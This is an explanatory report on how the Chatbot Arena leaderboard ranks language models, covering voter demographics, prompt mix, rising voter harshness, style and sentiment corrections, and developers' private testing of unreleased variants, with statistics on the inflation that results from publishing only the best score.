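A single score can still be a useful average even if the Bradley–Terry model behind it is wrong. When every pair of language models is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry order is the order of average win rates, and Arena weights its votes to approximate that condition. The average depends on which opponents are on the board. In the example of the overlooked faults, B leads A, but A would come first if C were removed.

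This defence works for someone choosing one model, such as the default assistant in a general chat app, for a large, mixed public whose requests resemble Arena's. It also works for a buyer with one main task, if one of Arena's category rankings fits that task and has enough votes. But category rankings don't help much with differences between people, because each one still gives a model a single score for all voters. So a service that offers its users a choice of three models may do badly by taking the top three from any of these lists, since all three could appeal to the same people.

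## Who votes, what they ask, and how their standards move

Every Arena ranking, overall or by category, is an average over whoever happens to vote and the prompts they bring. Arena does not sample its voters by age, sex, nationality, politics or any other demographic trait.

The fullest public record of Arena's voters is a log of 1.8 million battles that LMSYS released in August 2024. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used it in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* to follow voters over time. The log gives the two models, the vote, the time, the language of the prompt, some measurements of the text and a scrambled identifier for the voter. It doesn't record age, sex or country, so nobody can reweight the votes to match a population, the way a polling firm can give young men's answers less weight when its sample has too many of them.

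### The voters

Chiang, Zheng and colleagues expected their users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. Arena now describes its users as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but gives no proportions. Other volunteer arenas have a similar skew. *compar:IA* (2026), a paper on an arena run by the French government, reports that its voters tend to be already interested in AI or digital tools, and that publicity through schools and institutions reinforces this. It warns that these voters' preferences may not represent those of people with weaker digital skills.

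Most voters cast only a few votes. In its first three months the site collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). By January 2024 the average was 2.7 votes per user, and in the August 2024 log it was 3.7. Among votes on models that never changed, which make up 70% of the log, the most active 1% of identifiers cast 22%. The true concentration could be higher or lower, because these identifiers come from network addresses, so an office may share one and a person with a phone and a laptop may have two.

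The best data on individual voters also describe a much smaller site than today's. Monthly users rose from 800,000 to more than 5 million in about a year, according to Sacra's *$100M/year Nielsen of LLMs*, a profile of the company for investors. The company's figure of 150 countries doesn't help much either, because it counts every country equally, however many votes each supplies.

Language gives a rough idea of where voters come from. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English and 5% in Chinese, and no other language reached 2%. By the spring and summer of 2025, English had fallen to slightly more than half, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people who mainly use other languages now make up over half of ChatGPT's active users, so Arena's share of English may not be unusual.

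The other languages are less similar. The leading ones on ChatGPT are Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, while in the votes that Chen and colleagues analyzed they were Chinese, with 11%, and Russian, with 9%. Spanish had 1.7%, and Portuguese and Arabic had less. The comparison is loose because one source counts votes from 2023 and 2024 and the other counts more recent users. Even so, prompts in Russian received five times as many votes as prompts in Spanish, which would be unlikely if the voters were a representative sample of chatbot users.

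### The prompts

To find out what people ask, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Grouping prompts with similar numbers produced 600 clusters, which GPT-4 Turbo named from ten examples each. The largest, on word play and phonetics, held about 1% of prompts. Others covered poetry, recipes, letters, sports, fleet management and database queries. The researchers took the many small clusters as evidence that the prompts were diverse.

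However, the size of the largest cluster depends on how finely the method divides the prompts. Questions about Python games and C++ threads fall into separate clusters, although the same sort of person may ask both. When Jung and colleagues merged their 400 small groups of prompts from 2025 into broader ones, software development and AI together accounted for about 30% of prompts. LMArena labeled 26% of prompts from the same period as coding, 12% as creative writing and 7% as mathematics. So the prompts cover many subjects, but programmers' needs still have a large influence on the overall score.

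These shares also depend on the model that labels the prompts. The share labeled as instruction following dropped sharply in 2025, largely because LMArena had switched to a stricter labeling model. Of the prompts the old model put in this category, 57% belonged there, compared with 89% for the new one.

Many users come to test the models. *compar:IA* describes an experimental mindset in which people send short, simplified prompts instead of their real tasks. Some Arena prompts are also tests. Dunlap, Lu and colleagues, in *How Many User Prompts are New?*, compared the prompts from 355,575 battles between May and December 2024, counting those with close enough meanings as duplicates. About 75% of each day's prompts had no match on an earlier day, and fewer than 1% appeared in popular benchmarks. The repeats included well-known traps, such as asking how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry".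 In the week of 8 August 2024, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the share of new prompts fell as users asked it that question.

Many of the other repeats came from people resending their own prompts on the same day to a new pair of models. Removing these raised the share of unique prompts from 65% to 80%. Dunlap and colleagues find the habit encouraging because the same person judges more models by the same standard. Resending also makes that person's prompt count several times in the ranking.

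Arena caps votes from repeated prompts only when the prompts are worded identically and are among the most frequent 0.5%. The cap works well for "hi", which in various languages made up 2.1% of the prompts in the 2024 study. It probably works less well for questions that people reword. Jung and colleagues found the strawberry question 205 times in the 2025 data, in slightly different wordings.

Jung and colleagues also found more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings. Voters picked a winner in 79% of those battles, compared with about 73% across the whole dataset, even though two replies to "hi there" seldom differ much. They regard these choices as arbitrary. Some voters may really have preferred the warmer greeting, but that is weak evidence of which model is better at anything else.

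Easy prompts hide differences between models, which affects the scores. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several clusters and had GPT-4 Turbo compare an earlier GPT-4 with Meta's Llama 2 70B. The earlier GPT-4 won 97% of the time on programming games in Python, but only 58% on travel plans and 53% on film recommendations. With 30 prompts, 53% can't be distinguished statistically from an even split.

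Suppose half of all battles use difficult prompts, on which the stronger model wins 90% of the time, and half use easy prompts, on which neither model has an advantage. The stronger model wins 70% overall, which puts it 147 points ahead, compared with 382 points on the difficult prompts alone. As the share of easy prompts grows, the models appear closer together and ranking them takes more votes.

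Arena classifies about a third of prompts as hard and 5.5% as expert-level, and reports that the expert prompts separate models more sharply. Jung and colleagues had two language models check the answers to math questions with a definite solution. The checkers agreed in 2,143 battles, and both answers were correct in 67% of these. That may overstate how easy the questions were, since checkers are more likely to disagree on difficult ones. Voters still chose a winner in 56% of the battles with two correct answers, so something other than correctness decided those votes.

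### Chats that turn into battles

Since May 2026, the rankings have also included votes from people who did not ask for a battle, because Arena turns some direct chats into battles. People in the middle of a chat are probably working on their own tasks, which partly answers the objection that arena users are only testing models for fun.

Arena reports that the longer, harder prompts from these chats involve more coding and more detailed instructions. A model that is good at such work can therefore gain points because the mix of prompts has changed. Arena gradually added the votes collected between March and May and warned that scores might shift slightly.

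The first of the two biases Arena found in these votes favors the answer on the left. Ordinary battles in 2025 had no such tendency: in the data that Jung and colleagues used, the left answer won 35.8% of the time and the right answer 36.7%. Arena doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps people who want to get on with a task click the first acceptable answer. The column that Arena adds to the regression for this bias amounts to a constant c on top of the left-hand model's strength in these battles:

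P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^(right − left − c))

If the site shows each model on the left in half of its matchups, voters' bias toward one side gives no model an advantage, but it makes the votes less informative and pulls the scores slightly closer together.

Models have an advantage when a model from the same developer wrote the earlier part of the chat. This advantage doesn't cancel out in this way, because developers whose models are popular in direct mode get it more often.

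An early sign of this appeared in 2025, after a new version of the site let users continue a conversation once they had voted. The next two models both received the winning answer as part of the conversation. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds, and one session contained 118 votes. LMArena found that Google's Gemini models won less often after the first round, but the drop was smaller when the previous answer came from another Gemini model. Results for OpenAI's models were mixed.

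Arena uses a single column for the same-developer advantage, so it subtracts the same amount for every developer. If Gemini models gain more from following another model by the same developer than OpenAI's models do, this corrects Gemini too little and OpenAI too much. The advantage may arise because a model continues more smoothly from text like its own, which is a good reason to remove it. But the user also chose the model they were chatting with and may like that developer's style, in which case the correction removes some genuine preference.

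### Harsher verdicts on unchanged models

Voters' standards can change as well. People often complain that a chatbot has become worse, and sometimes the company has changed the model. Chen and colleagues tested whether people also become harder to please when a model stays the same. They kept only battles between models with fixed versions, which were either dated releases that the developer had promised not to change or open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This left 1,260,967 votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

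In one model of voting, each voter has a threshold of acceptable quality. The voter chooses "both are bad" if neither answer reaches it, and otherwise picks the better answer. Choosing "both are bad" is an absolute judgment because it measures the answers against the voter's own standard, while picking a winner is a relative judgment that only compares them with each other. If thresholds rise, absolute judgments should become harsher, while relative ones may stay the same.

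To measure the change, they gave each pair of models its own starting level and estimated a common trend:

chance of "both are bad" = level for this pair + β × months since May 2023

The levels account for how good or bad each pair is, so β reflects only changes in how people judged the same two models. β was 1.71 percentage points a month (standard error 0.18), on an average share of 17.1%. The rise was 1.91 points a month from January to August 2024, when voters cast 92% of these votes.

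Few pairs of models stayed on the site for the whole period. A typical vote was on a pair that people judged for only about two months, so the long trend comes from many short, overlapping records. But the trend also appears without a regression in the fourteen pairs with at least fifty votes in both mid-2023 and 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes rose in every one of these pairs, and from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

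Chen and colleagues repeated the estimate in 28 ways to test other possible explanations for the rise, such as people asking harder questions, companies changing how they ran the models, or a site redesign encouraging use of the button. The estimated rise was between 0.97 and 2.61 points a month, and it was statistically significant in all but one case, which had few votes. They also ran separate tests on individual voters, shown in the last three rows below.

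| Votes compared | Monthly rise in "both are bad" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All votes on unchanged pairs | 1.71 |
| Adjusted for the prompt's language, subject and difficulty | 1.63 |
| Easy, single-turn prompts in English | 1.30 |
| Dated OpenAI and Anthropic models only | 1.41 |
| Open-weight models only | 2.12 |
| Models whose answers kept a stable length | 1.16 |
| Within periods between changes to the voting page | 1.03 |
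| Most active 1% of voters removed | 1.65 |
| Same voter over time | 1.90 |
| Same voter judging the same pair again | 2.30 |
| First votes of newcomers, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

Even when a model's version is fixed, a company can change its hidden instructions or output limit, which often changes how much the model writes. The row on answer length covers models that showed no sign of such a change, and the trend held among them. It also held in each of the seven most common languages, ranging from 1.52 points a month in Japanese to 3.75 in Korean.

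Prompts are the hardest explanation to rule out because the log contains no text. Chen and colleagues had to rely on labels for features such as complexity and specialist knowledge, which a language model had assigned to every prompt by the same criteria. They calculate that unrecorded features of the prompts would have to be 36 times as strongly tied to the trend as the recorded ones to explain it away. Under a more generous assumption about how much prompts influence votes, the figure falls to 2.7, which makes prompts a more plausible, though still unlikely, explanation for the whole rise.

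The rows on individual voters show that the 24,508 identifiers whose votes spanned at least a month became harsher over time, so the rise isn't only due to critics replacing enthusiasts. Newcomers also had higher standards. A first vote in August 2024 was 11.6 percentage points more likely to be "both are bad" than a first vote on the same pair in May 2023. These newcomers had no earlier Arena votes in the log, so they probably formed their standards by using AI elsewhere. Meeting a strong model in the previous battle did not make the next verdict harsher, which suggests that expectations rise slowly.

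Relative judgments held steady on average in 2024. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share changed by 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by about 14 points over the same seven and a half months. The flat average could hide pairs of models that moved in opposite directions. In 2023, the stronger model's share fell by as much as 9 points in the early months, when there were few votes on a small set of models, and levelled off only around December.

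This is mostly good news for the leaderboard, since its order depends on who wins. The gaps between scores are more easily affected. In Chen and colleagues' own ratings, a "both are bad" vote counts as half a win for each model, just like a tie. Suppose 70% of votes on a pair pick a winner, and the stronger model gets two thirds of them, which puts it 83 rating points ahead. If some of those votes become "both are bad", so that only 56% pick a winner, and the stronger model still gets two thirds of them, its lead shrinks to 66 points. The two models look closer even though neither has changed.

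Absolute judgments from different years are not comparable without an adjustment. Models on the site improved so much that one from the August 2024 battles should score about 78% against one from May 2023. Yet "both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The August figure includes a week of unusually heavy traffic in which rejections jumped, but even without that week, rejections rose by 1.56 points a month for unchanged pairs of models. Someone using the overall share to measure progress would wrongly conclude that there had been none, and a developer tracking rejections of one unchanged model would wrongly conclude that it was getting worse.

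Chen and colleagues suggest keeping some unchanged models on the site as a fixed reference. They tested this on eighteen models. For each model, they estimated each month's general shift in harshness from battles that did not involve it, then subtracted that shift from the model's own results. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. Developers who train models on people's judgments of whether an answer is acceptable face the same problem. Pooling judgments from 2023 and 2024 mixes two standards, because an answer that passed in 2023 might fail in 2024.

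Chen and colleagues can't tell whether voters demanded more or read more closely and noticed more faults, and their data end in August 2024. Extending the series to 2026 would take some care, because converted chats contribute no "both are bad" votes and a user who dislikes both answers may well skip the battle instead. The share of "both are bad" votes could therefore have fallen since 12 May even if voters' standards did not.

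## How length, formatting and tone sway votes

When both answers to a math question are correct, Arena's voters still pick a winner more than half the time. Some of those votes probably depend on how the answers are written and laid out. The platform's researchers set out to measure this in August 2024, partly because they were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked very high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than their reputation suggested. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced style control, a correction that estimates the scores models would get if the two answers in every battle had the same length and formatting.

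### How style control works

Style control starts by counting four features of each answer. One is its length in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model produces one at a time. The others are the numbers of headers, bold passages and list items. For each feature, the researchers compare the two answers in a battle:

relative difference = (left − right) / (left + right)

Dividing by the combined length makes 20 extra tokens count for more when both answers are short. The relative difference between 40 tokens and 20 is 20/60, or 0.33, while between 520 and 500 it is 20/1,020, or 0.02. The researchers then rescale each feature so that one unit equals one standard deviation across all battles, which is roughly how much the difference typically varies between battles.

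The four rescaled differences become extra columns in the regression:

P(left beats right) = 1 / (1 + e^(right − left − s))

s = γ₁ × length + γ₂ × lists + γ₃ × headers + γ₄ × bold

Here "left" and "right" are the strengths of the two models, and each γ is a coefficient shared by all models and voters. The fit estimates the strengths and coefficients together. The leaderboard uses only the strengths, which is equivalent to setting s to zero.

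In 2024 the coefficients were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. An answer one unit longer than its rival therefore has its odds of winning multiplied by e^0.249, or 1.28. This raises an even match to a 56% chance of winning, the same as a lead of 43 points. One unit of any other feature adds only 3 to 5 points. Length is measured as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their total, and one unit is a standard deviation of that ratio, so it is not a fixed number of words. If the standard deviation were 0.3, for example, an answer of 650 tokens would be one unit longer than an answer of 350.

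Length and formatting are hard to separate because longer answers tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111 and the one for bold from 0.019 to 0.056. The small formatting coefficients in the regression that includes length therefore don't show that voters hardly notice formatting.

The correction moved some models a long way, whichever features it used:

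| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus gained much more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, which suggests that its plain layout had been losing it votes. On hard prompts, it rose from 14th to 7th, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 4th to 11th. Many models shared ranks at the time, so a modest change in score could move a model several places.

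### Tone and emoji

By April 2025 the researchers had noticed that newer models sounded more emotional, and they extended the method to tone, calling the new version sentiment control. For LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each reply on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive, and they also counted emoji.

Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. These win rates aren't adjusted for other factors, so the very positive answers may also have won because they were longer or came from better models. The regression, which adjusts for both, gave much smaller effects of 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji had almost no effect, at −0.004. When length and formatting were left out, the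 coefficient for a very positive tone rose to 0.042.

Controlling for sentiment lowered the rankings of Grok 3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and raised that of the more subdued Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Negativity did not always hurt, since very negative answers beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is probably because some users ask a model to "roast" them and want a harsh answer.

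The tone labels also pick up differences in content. LMArena's example of a very negative answer is a curt but correct reply that Egypt was never transported across the Golden Gate Bridge. Its example of a negative answer gets a riddle about sisters wrong. A voter who rejected that answer may have objected to the mistake rather than the tone.

### What the default ranking corrects

*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025. The paper lists the same four style features as in 2024, which don't include tone or emoji. Arena added corrections for the left-hand bias and the same-maker advantage to the regression a year later. The search leaderboard is an exception, because Arena returned it to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model in August 2025 after noticing that style had different effects there.

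A points lead in the default ranking now gives the chance of winning when the two answers match in length and formatting. If the leader also writes longer answers, it will probably win more often than that, and if it writes shorter ones, less often. Predicting how Arena's users will actually vote therefore requires adding the style terms back to the style-controlled score.

Results with and without style control can differ a lot. In the RSI Arena study, ten AI agents each trained a chat model from the same NVIDIA base model. Visitors to a site modeled on Arena compared these models with each other and with NVIDIA's own chat version. In 65 extra battles in the second round, NVIDIA's version won 39 and lost 18 against the model trained by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet the style-controlled ratings for that round put the Astra-trained model seven points ahead, effectively a tie. Some of the extra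 battles used web search, which the ratings exclude, but NVIDIA's version was also ahead of the Astra-trained model in the ratings without style control.

### How much style still explains

LMArena reported in July 2025 that its style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. Coefficients fitted to other crowds' votes differ, even with the same features and formula. The last two columns of the table come from Huang, Wang and colleagues, who fitted each round of their study separately.

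| Feature | Arena, 2024 | Arena with tone added, 2025 | RSI Arena, round 1 | RSI Arena, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 | 0.169 | 0.394 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 | 0.294 | 0.222 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.029 | −0.007 | 0.117 |
| Bold | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.223 | −0.007 |

Both rounds were small, with 795 and 1,096 votes, and the interval for length in the first round runs from −0.036 to 0.370. Some of the variation is therefore noise. But the coefficient for lists is clearly higher than Arena's in both rounds, so a correction estimated on one site can't simply be applied to another.

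The longer answer won 72% of the decisive votes in the first round. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Scale AI, a data company that interrupts users' ordinary chats to ask them to compare two answers, found a similar pattern. In its *SEAL Showdown* (2025), answers won 67% of the time when they were 2,000 tokens longer than their rivals and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suspects that users saw the wait as a sign of careful thought, and it corrects for loading time as well as length and formatting.

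Liu (2026) tested how well style alone could predict the winner by training a program on about 98,000 battles that Arena had released. The program used eleven features, such as word count, bold text and paragraph count, but not the meaning of the answers. Given one random win and one random loss, it ranked the win higher 65.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its penalty for inaccurate predictions was only 4.4% lower than that for guessing, so style does influence votes but leaves most of the result unexplained.

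Liu also looked at battles between models whose overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other. Style features still ranked the win higher 58.5% of the time, compared with 53% for the models' win rates. This isn't enough evidence for Liu's conclusion that the top of the leaderboard has become "a beauty pageant". Win rates were bound to predict poorly in these battles because Liu chose models with nearly equal win rates. Style features also describe the specific answers that voters read, so they can reflect differences in quality. For example, a model that misunderstands a question may well write a shorter answer than usual.

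The largest recent study, *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), analyzed 137,293 decisive votes on French conversations from the French government's arena, keeping only the text that users had seen when they voted. It measured bold text and length, along with features that Arena leaves out, such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. With all the features in the regression, a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text raised the odds of winning by 11%, in length by 8.3% and in variety of vocabulary by 16.8%. These figures aren't directly comparable with Arena's, because the French study used plain differences between the answers instead of relative ones.

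The vocabulary result matters for style control because Arena doesn't adjust for vocabulary variety. The measure counts different words within stretches of 50 words and was almost unrelated to answer length, so the result isn't a side effect of length. But more varied vocabulary might come from a more specific answer, so it isn't clearly a matter of style.

Bold text raised an answer's odds of winning by 15.8% when users voted after one prompt but by only 3.1% when they voted after several, while the effect of vocabulary hardly changed. People may rely less on formatting once they have worked with an answer. But users choose whether to continue, so the two groups of conversations may differ in other ways.

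Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places and GPT-5.3 rose 43. On 27 July 2026, the French site's own style control, which is on by default, moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### When longer answers are better answers

Style control works as intended if length and formatting sway voters without making answers better. The main objection is that a longer answer can win because it contains more of what the user needed. LMSYS raised this problem itself, using the example of a reasoning question, where writing out the steps makes an answer both longer and more likely to be right.

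Even when the regression includes a strength for every model, the length coefficient can pick up real differences in quality. Suppose model A usually writes more than model B, but loses more often when it writes less. The regression attributes those losses to length, but A may have written less because it refused the request or skipped a step. The correction then takes away credit for quality from any model that is consistently thorough. At Arena's 2024 coefficient, a model whose answers average one unit longer than its opponents' loses 43 points, whether the extra text is a useful explanation or padding. That is more than the 29 points between first and twelfth place in late November 2026.

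*Remembered as Brief* (2026) provides experimental evidence that longer answers contain more useful content. Models answered questions with or without a note that the user preferred short answers, and the researchers checked which critical and optional items each answer included. With the note, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's median answer shrank from 478 words to 84, and the share of critical items it included fell from 88% to 70%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's median fell from 530 words to 152, and its share of critical items from 96% to 89%. The models cut optional items more heavily, so much of the lost text was less important, but a voter would still often have had good reason to prefer the longer answer.

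The correction can also be too small. It assumes that every extra unit of relative length has the same effect on the log-odds. In the French votes, a standard deviation of extra length raised the odds by 44.6% among shorter answers and by 6.3% among longer ones. Arena's relative differences partly account for this, because the same number of extra tokens counts for less when both answers are long, but the adjustment may not be the right size. Voters may also respond to features outside the regression, such as tone.

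After the first round of RSI Arena, each agent received the votes on its own model and three more days to improve it. The model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had been writing very short answers, and their median length rose from 61 tokens to 508. Its gap to NVIDIA's version shrank from 207 points to 35 in the style-controlled ratings, which should have cancelled any advantage from length alone. The longer answers may simply have been more useful, which is easy to believe when the old ones were only a few sentences long, or the correction may have been too weak for such a large change in length.

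Models could also do well without writing longer answers. The Astra-trained model stayed level with NVIDIA's version even though its median answer fell from 519 tokens to 305, and another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed about the same length.

### Changing style without changing content

An experiment could show more about how presentation affects votes than another regression could. LMSYS said in 2024 that it hoped to run randomized trials, and Zilinskas and colleagues still call for experiments that vary presentation while holding content fixed. This is fairly easy for formatting, since researchers could remove the bold and header formatting from half of the answers and leave every word in place. It is harder for length, because making an answer longer also adds content.

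*JudgmentBench* (2026) had trouble separating a bias toward length from a preference for quality. Its original comparisons used answers deliberately written at different levels of quality, and the better answer was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. People chose the better answer 66.9% of the time, but they could have been responding to its quality or its length. The researchers then generated new versions of weaker answers, made them longer than the excellent ones, and asked the same people to judge again. They concluded that this still did not isolate a bias toward length, because a longer answer may contain more useful analysis and regenerating it may change its quality in other ways.

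A less direct check is to compare the rankings with benchmarks that don't use votes. If style control removes a bias that hides ability, the corrected ranking should agree with them better. Zilinskas and colleagues tried this with seven benchmarks and found no improvement. On the broadest, which covered 38 of their models, the rank correlation was 0.717 for the uncorrected ranking, 0.703 after correcting for formatting and 0.635 after correcting for everything. Correcting for formatting lowered the correlation on all seven, although each difference could have been due to chance. The models that moved most on the French site's own leaderboard, including GPT-5.3, were missing from the broadest benchmark. The results therefore don't support the idea that the corrected ranking measures ability better, though they don't show that the correction is harmful either.

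### Is style part of what people want?

Defenders of uncorrected votes can argue that a clear layout and a full explanation are part of a good answer. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length carried more weight in people's ratings than any other feature. When participants described what they wanted in their own words, 24% asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers and 7% for shorter ones. Those who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations also gave length less weight in their ratings. This pattern fits a genuine preference and is hard to explain if length merely fools people. It also means that Arena's single coefficient for length averages over people who want different things.

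But the longer answers people prefer may not help them more. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student showed understanding in the next turn. Concrete explanations were associated with better understanding at any given length. The tutor may have written more when a student was already struggling, so the extra words may not have caused the confusion. In medicine, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that preferred answers were systematically longer, and that preference was associated with worse results on the criteria most important for safety. A patient could be worse off for following an answer they sincerely preferred.

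Which ranking is more useful depends partly on whether the reader can change a model's style. Someone who uses a chatbot as it comes gets its style along with its content, so the uncorrected ranking is closer to their experience. A company building its own product can tell a model to write briefly and avoid headers, so the corrected ranking is more relevant to it. But models asked to be brief also leave out some critical information. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings side by side so readers can see how much a model's position depends on the correction.

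## Private testing and selective disclosure by AI developers

Arena lets developers enter unreleased versions of a model in battles under invented names and tells them how each one scored, so they can learn which style voters prefer. A developer can test several private variants, release the one that scored best, and leave the other scores unpublished. The practice drew wide attention in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models.

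### The Llama 4 release

Meta's launch announcement credited Llama 4 Maverick with "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena" (quoted in Willison, 2025), which was enough for second place. But people who tried Maverick elsewhere found that it behaved quite differently from the model on Arena, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The high score belonged to a different model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which Meta had not released.

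Meta told The Verge that this was a version optimized for chat, one of several it was experimenting with. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that Arena didn't specifically ban customized models and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The article adds, however, that readers had no indication that the result didn't apply to the freely available model. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, blamed the uneven quality on services that were still setting the models up, and denied that Meta had trained on test sets. That denial isn't relevant to the Arena score, because Arena has no answer key to train on.

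Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. The model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Style control moved it from second place to fifth. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 8 April, Arena said Meta should have made clear that the experimental model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and promised to tighten its own policies.

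Arena then tested the version of Maverick that Meta had released. By 12 April it ranked 32nd, and Digital Watch's *Benchmark backlash hits Meta's Maverick model* noted that it was behind older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Decoder cautions that the gaps between neighboring models were often marginal, so the fall of thirty places makes the difference look larger than it was. According to Slashdot's *Results Were Fudged*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

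Requiring the released model to be the same as the tested one would have prevented this, but a company could still test many variants and release the one that happened to score best.

### How many variants developers tested

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the Llama 4 release. Their audit used records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so to count private variants the team wrote a program that visited the site from January to March 2025, entered about 150 battles a day and asked both models who they were. It collected 5,864 battles. The program voted only for ties, and Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the visits should not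 have affected any model's score.

The team attributed an unknown model to Meta if it kept giving answers such as "Llama, trained by Meta". On the main board, the team found 27 private variants from Meta, followed by 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. In about 500 more battles on the board for questions about images, it found another 16 from Meta, for a total of 43. It found only one private variant each from xAI and Reka, a smaller company, and none from academic labs.

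Models can be wrong about who made them. Some of Arena's own experimental models, for instance, identified themselves as ChatGPT, and a model that another company had built on Llama might name Meta. Still, 20 of Meta's 27 variants named Meta in at least eight replies each. The evidence is weaker for the other seven, a numbered series called "unicorn-engine", which gave between one and four such replies each. The true totals could also be higher, because the team could not identify the makers of another 14 private models. Arena disputed several other figures in the paper but not this count.

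The three months of data covered the run-up to a Meta launch, so companies that launched at other times may look less active than they were. Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before this period. A Google model took first place on 14 November 2024, an OpenAI model replaced it on 20 November, and a different Google model was on top the next day. Singh and colleagues doubt that one company could produce two leading models within a week unless it was testing several at once. That seems likely, but the rankings don't show how many models were being tested.

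Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which sells language models and competes on Arena, or for its research arm. Others were at the Allen Institute for AI and at universities including Princeton, Stanford and MIT. The researchers disclose these affiliations in the paper, and also that the project began because Cohere suspected Arena was showing its model to users less often than its rivals' models. They published the code names and replies on which they based their attributions, so readers can check them.

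The team never saw the scores of other companies' private variants, which is a larger gap in the evidence. The audit shows that Meta had at least 27 chances to get a high score, but not how far apart the variants' scores were or how much weight Meta gave them when it chose a model.

### Why the best of several scores is too high

Arena first responded that it had designed its policy to stop providers from simply reporting their highest score, because it publishes a score only for the model they release. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed by this answer. A provider can see all its scores before choosing which model to release, so the published score may well be the highest anyway.

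Publishing only the best score from several private tests tends to overstate a model's quality, even if all the variants tested are equally good. Each measured score is the variant's true score plus random error from the limited number of votes. The typical size of that error is the standard error, which is about half the margin of error on the leaderboard. If a provider tests N equally good variants and keeps the one with the highest measured score, it will tend to keep the one with the largest error in its favor.

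Let F(x) be the chance that one variant's measured score is below x. If the errors are independent, the chance that all N scores are below x is F(x) multiplied by itself N times, or F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x) whenever the outcome is uncertain, so the best score tends to be higher than a single score. The average difference is the area between the two curves:

E[best of N] − E[one score] = ∫ (F(x) − F(x)^N) dx

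Singh and colleagues use this formula to prove that the difference is always positive if there are at least two variants and any noise. When the errors follow a bell curve, the difference is the standard error times a number that depends only on how many variants there are. For 27 variants that number is 2.0, so with a standard error of 10 points, the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants will score about 20 points too high on average.

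For evenly matched models, the standard error is roughly 347 divided by the square root of the number of votes. A standard error of 10 points therefore corresponds to about 1,200 votes, slightly above Arena's minimum of 1,000.

| Equal variants tested | Gain in standard errors | Gain in points with 1,200 votes each | Gain in points with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
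| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 | 9.8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22.5 | 14.3 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few variants. Going from 10 to 50 adds only about 7 points at 1,200 votes each.

A 20-point lead gives a model only a 52.9% chance of winning any one battle, but 20 points was most of the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. A provider whose model had a true rating 20 points below a rival's would, on average, match the rival's score by publishing the best of 27 scores.

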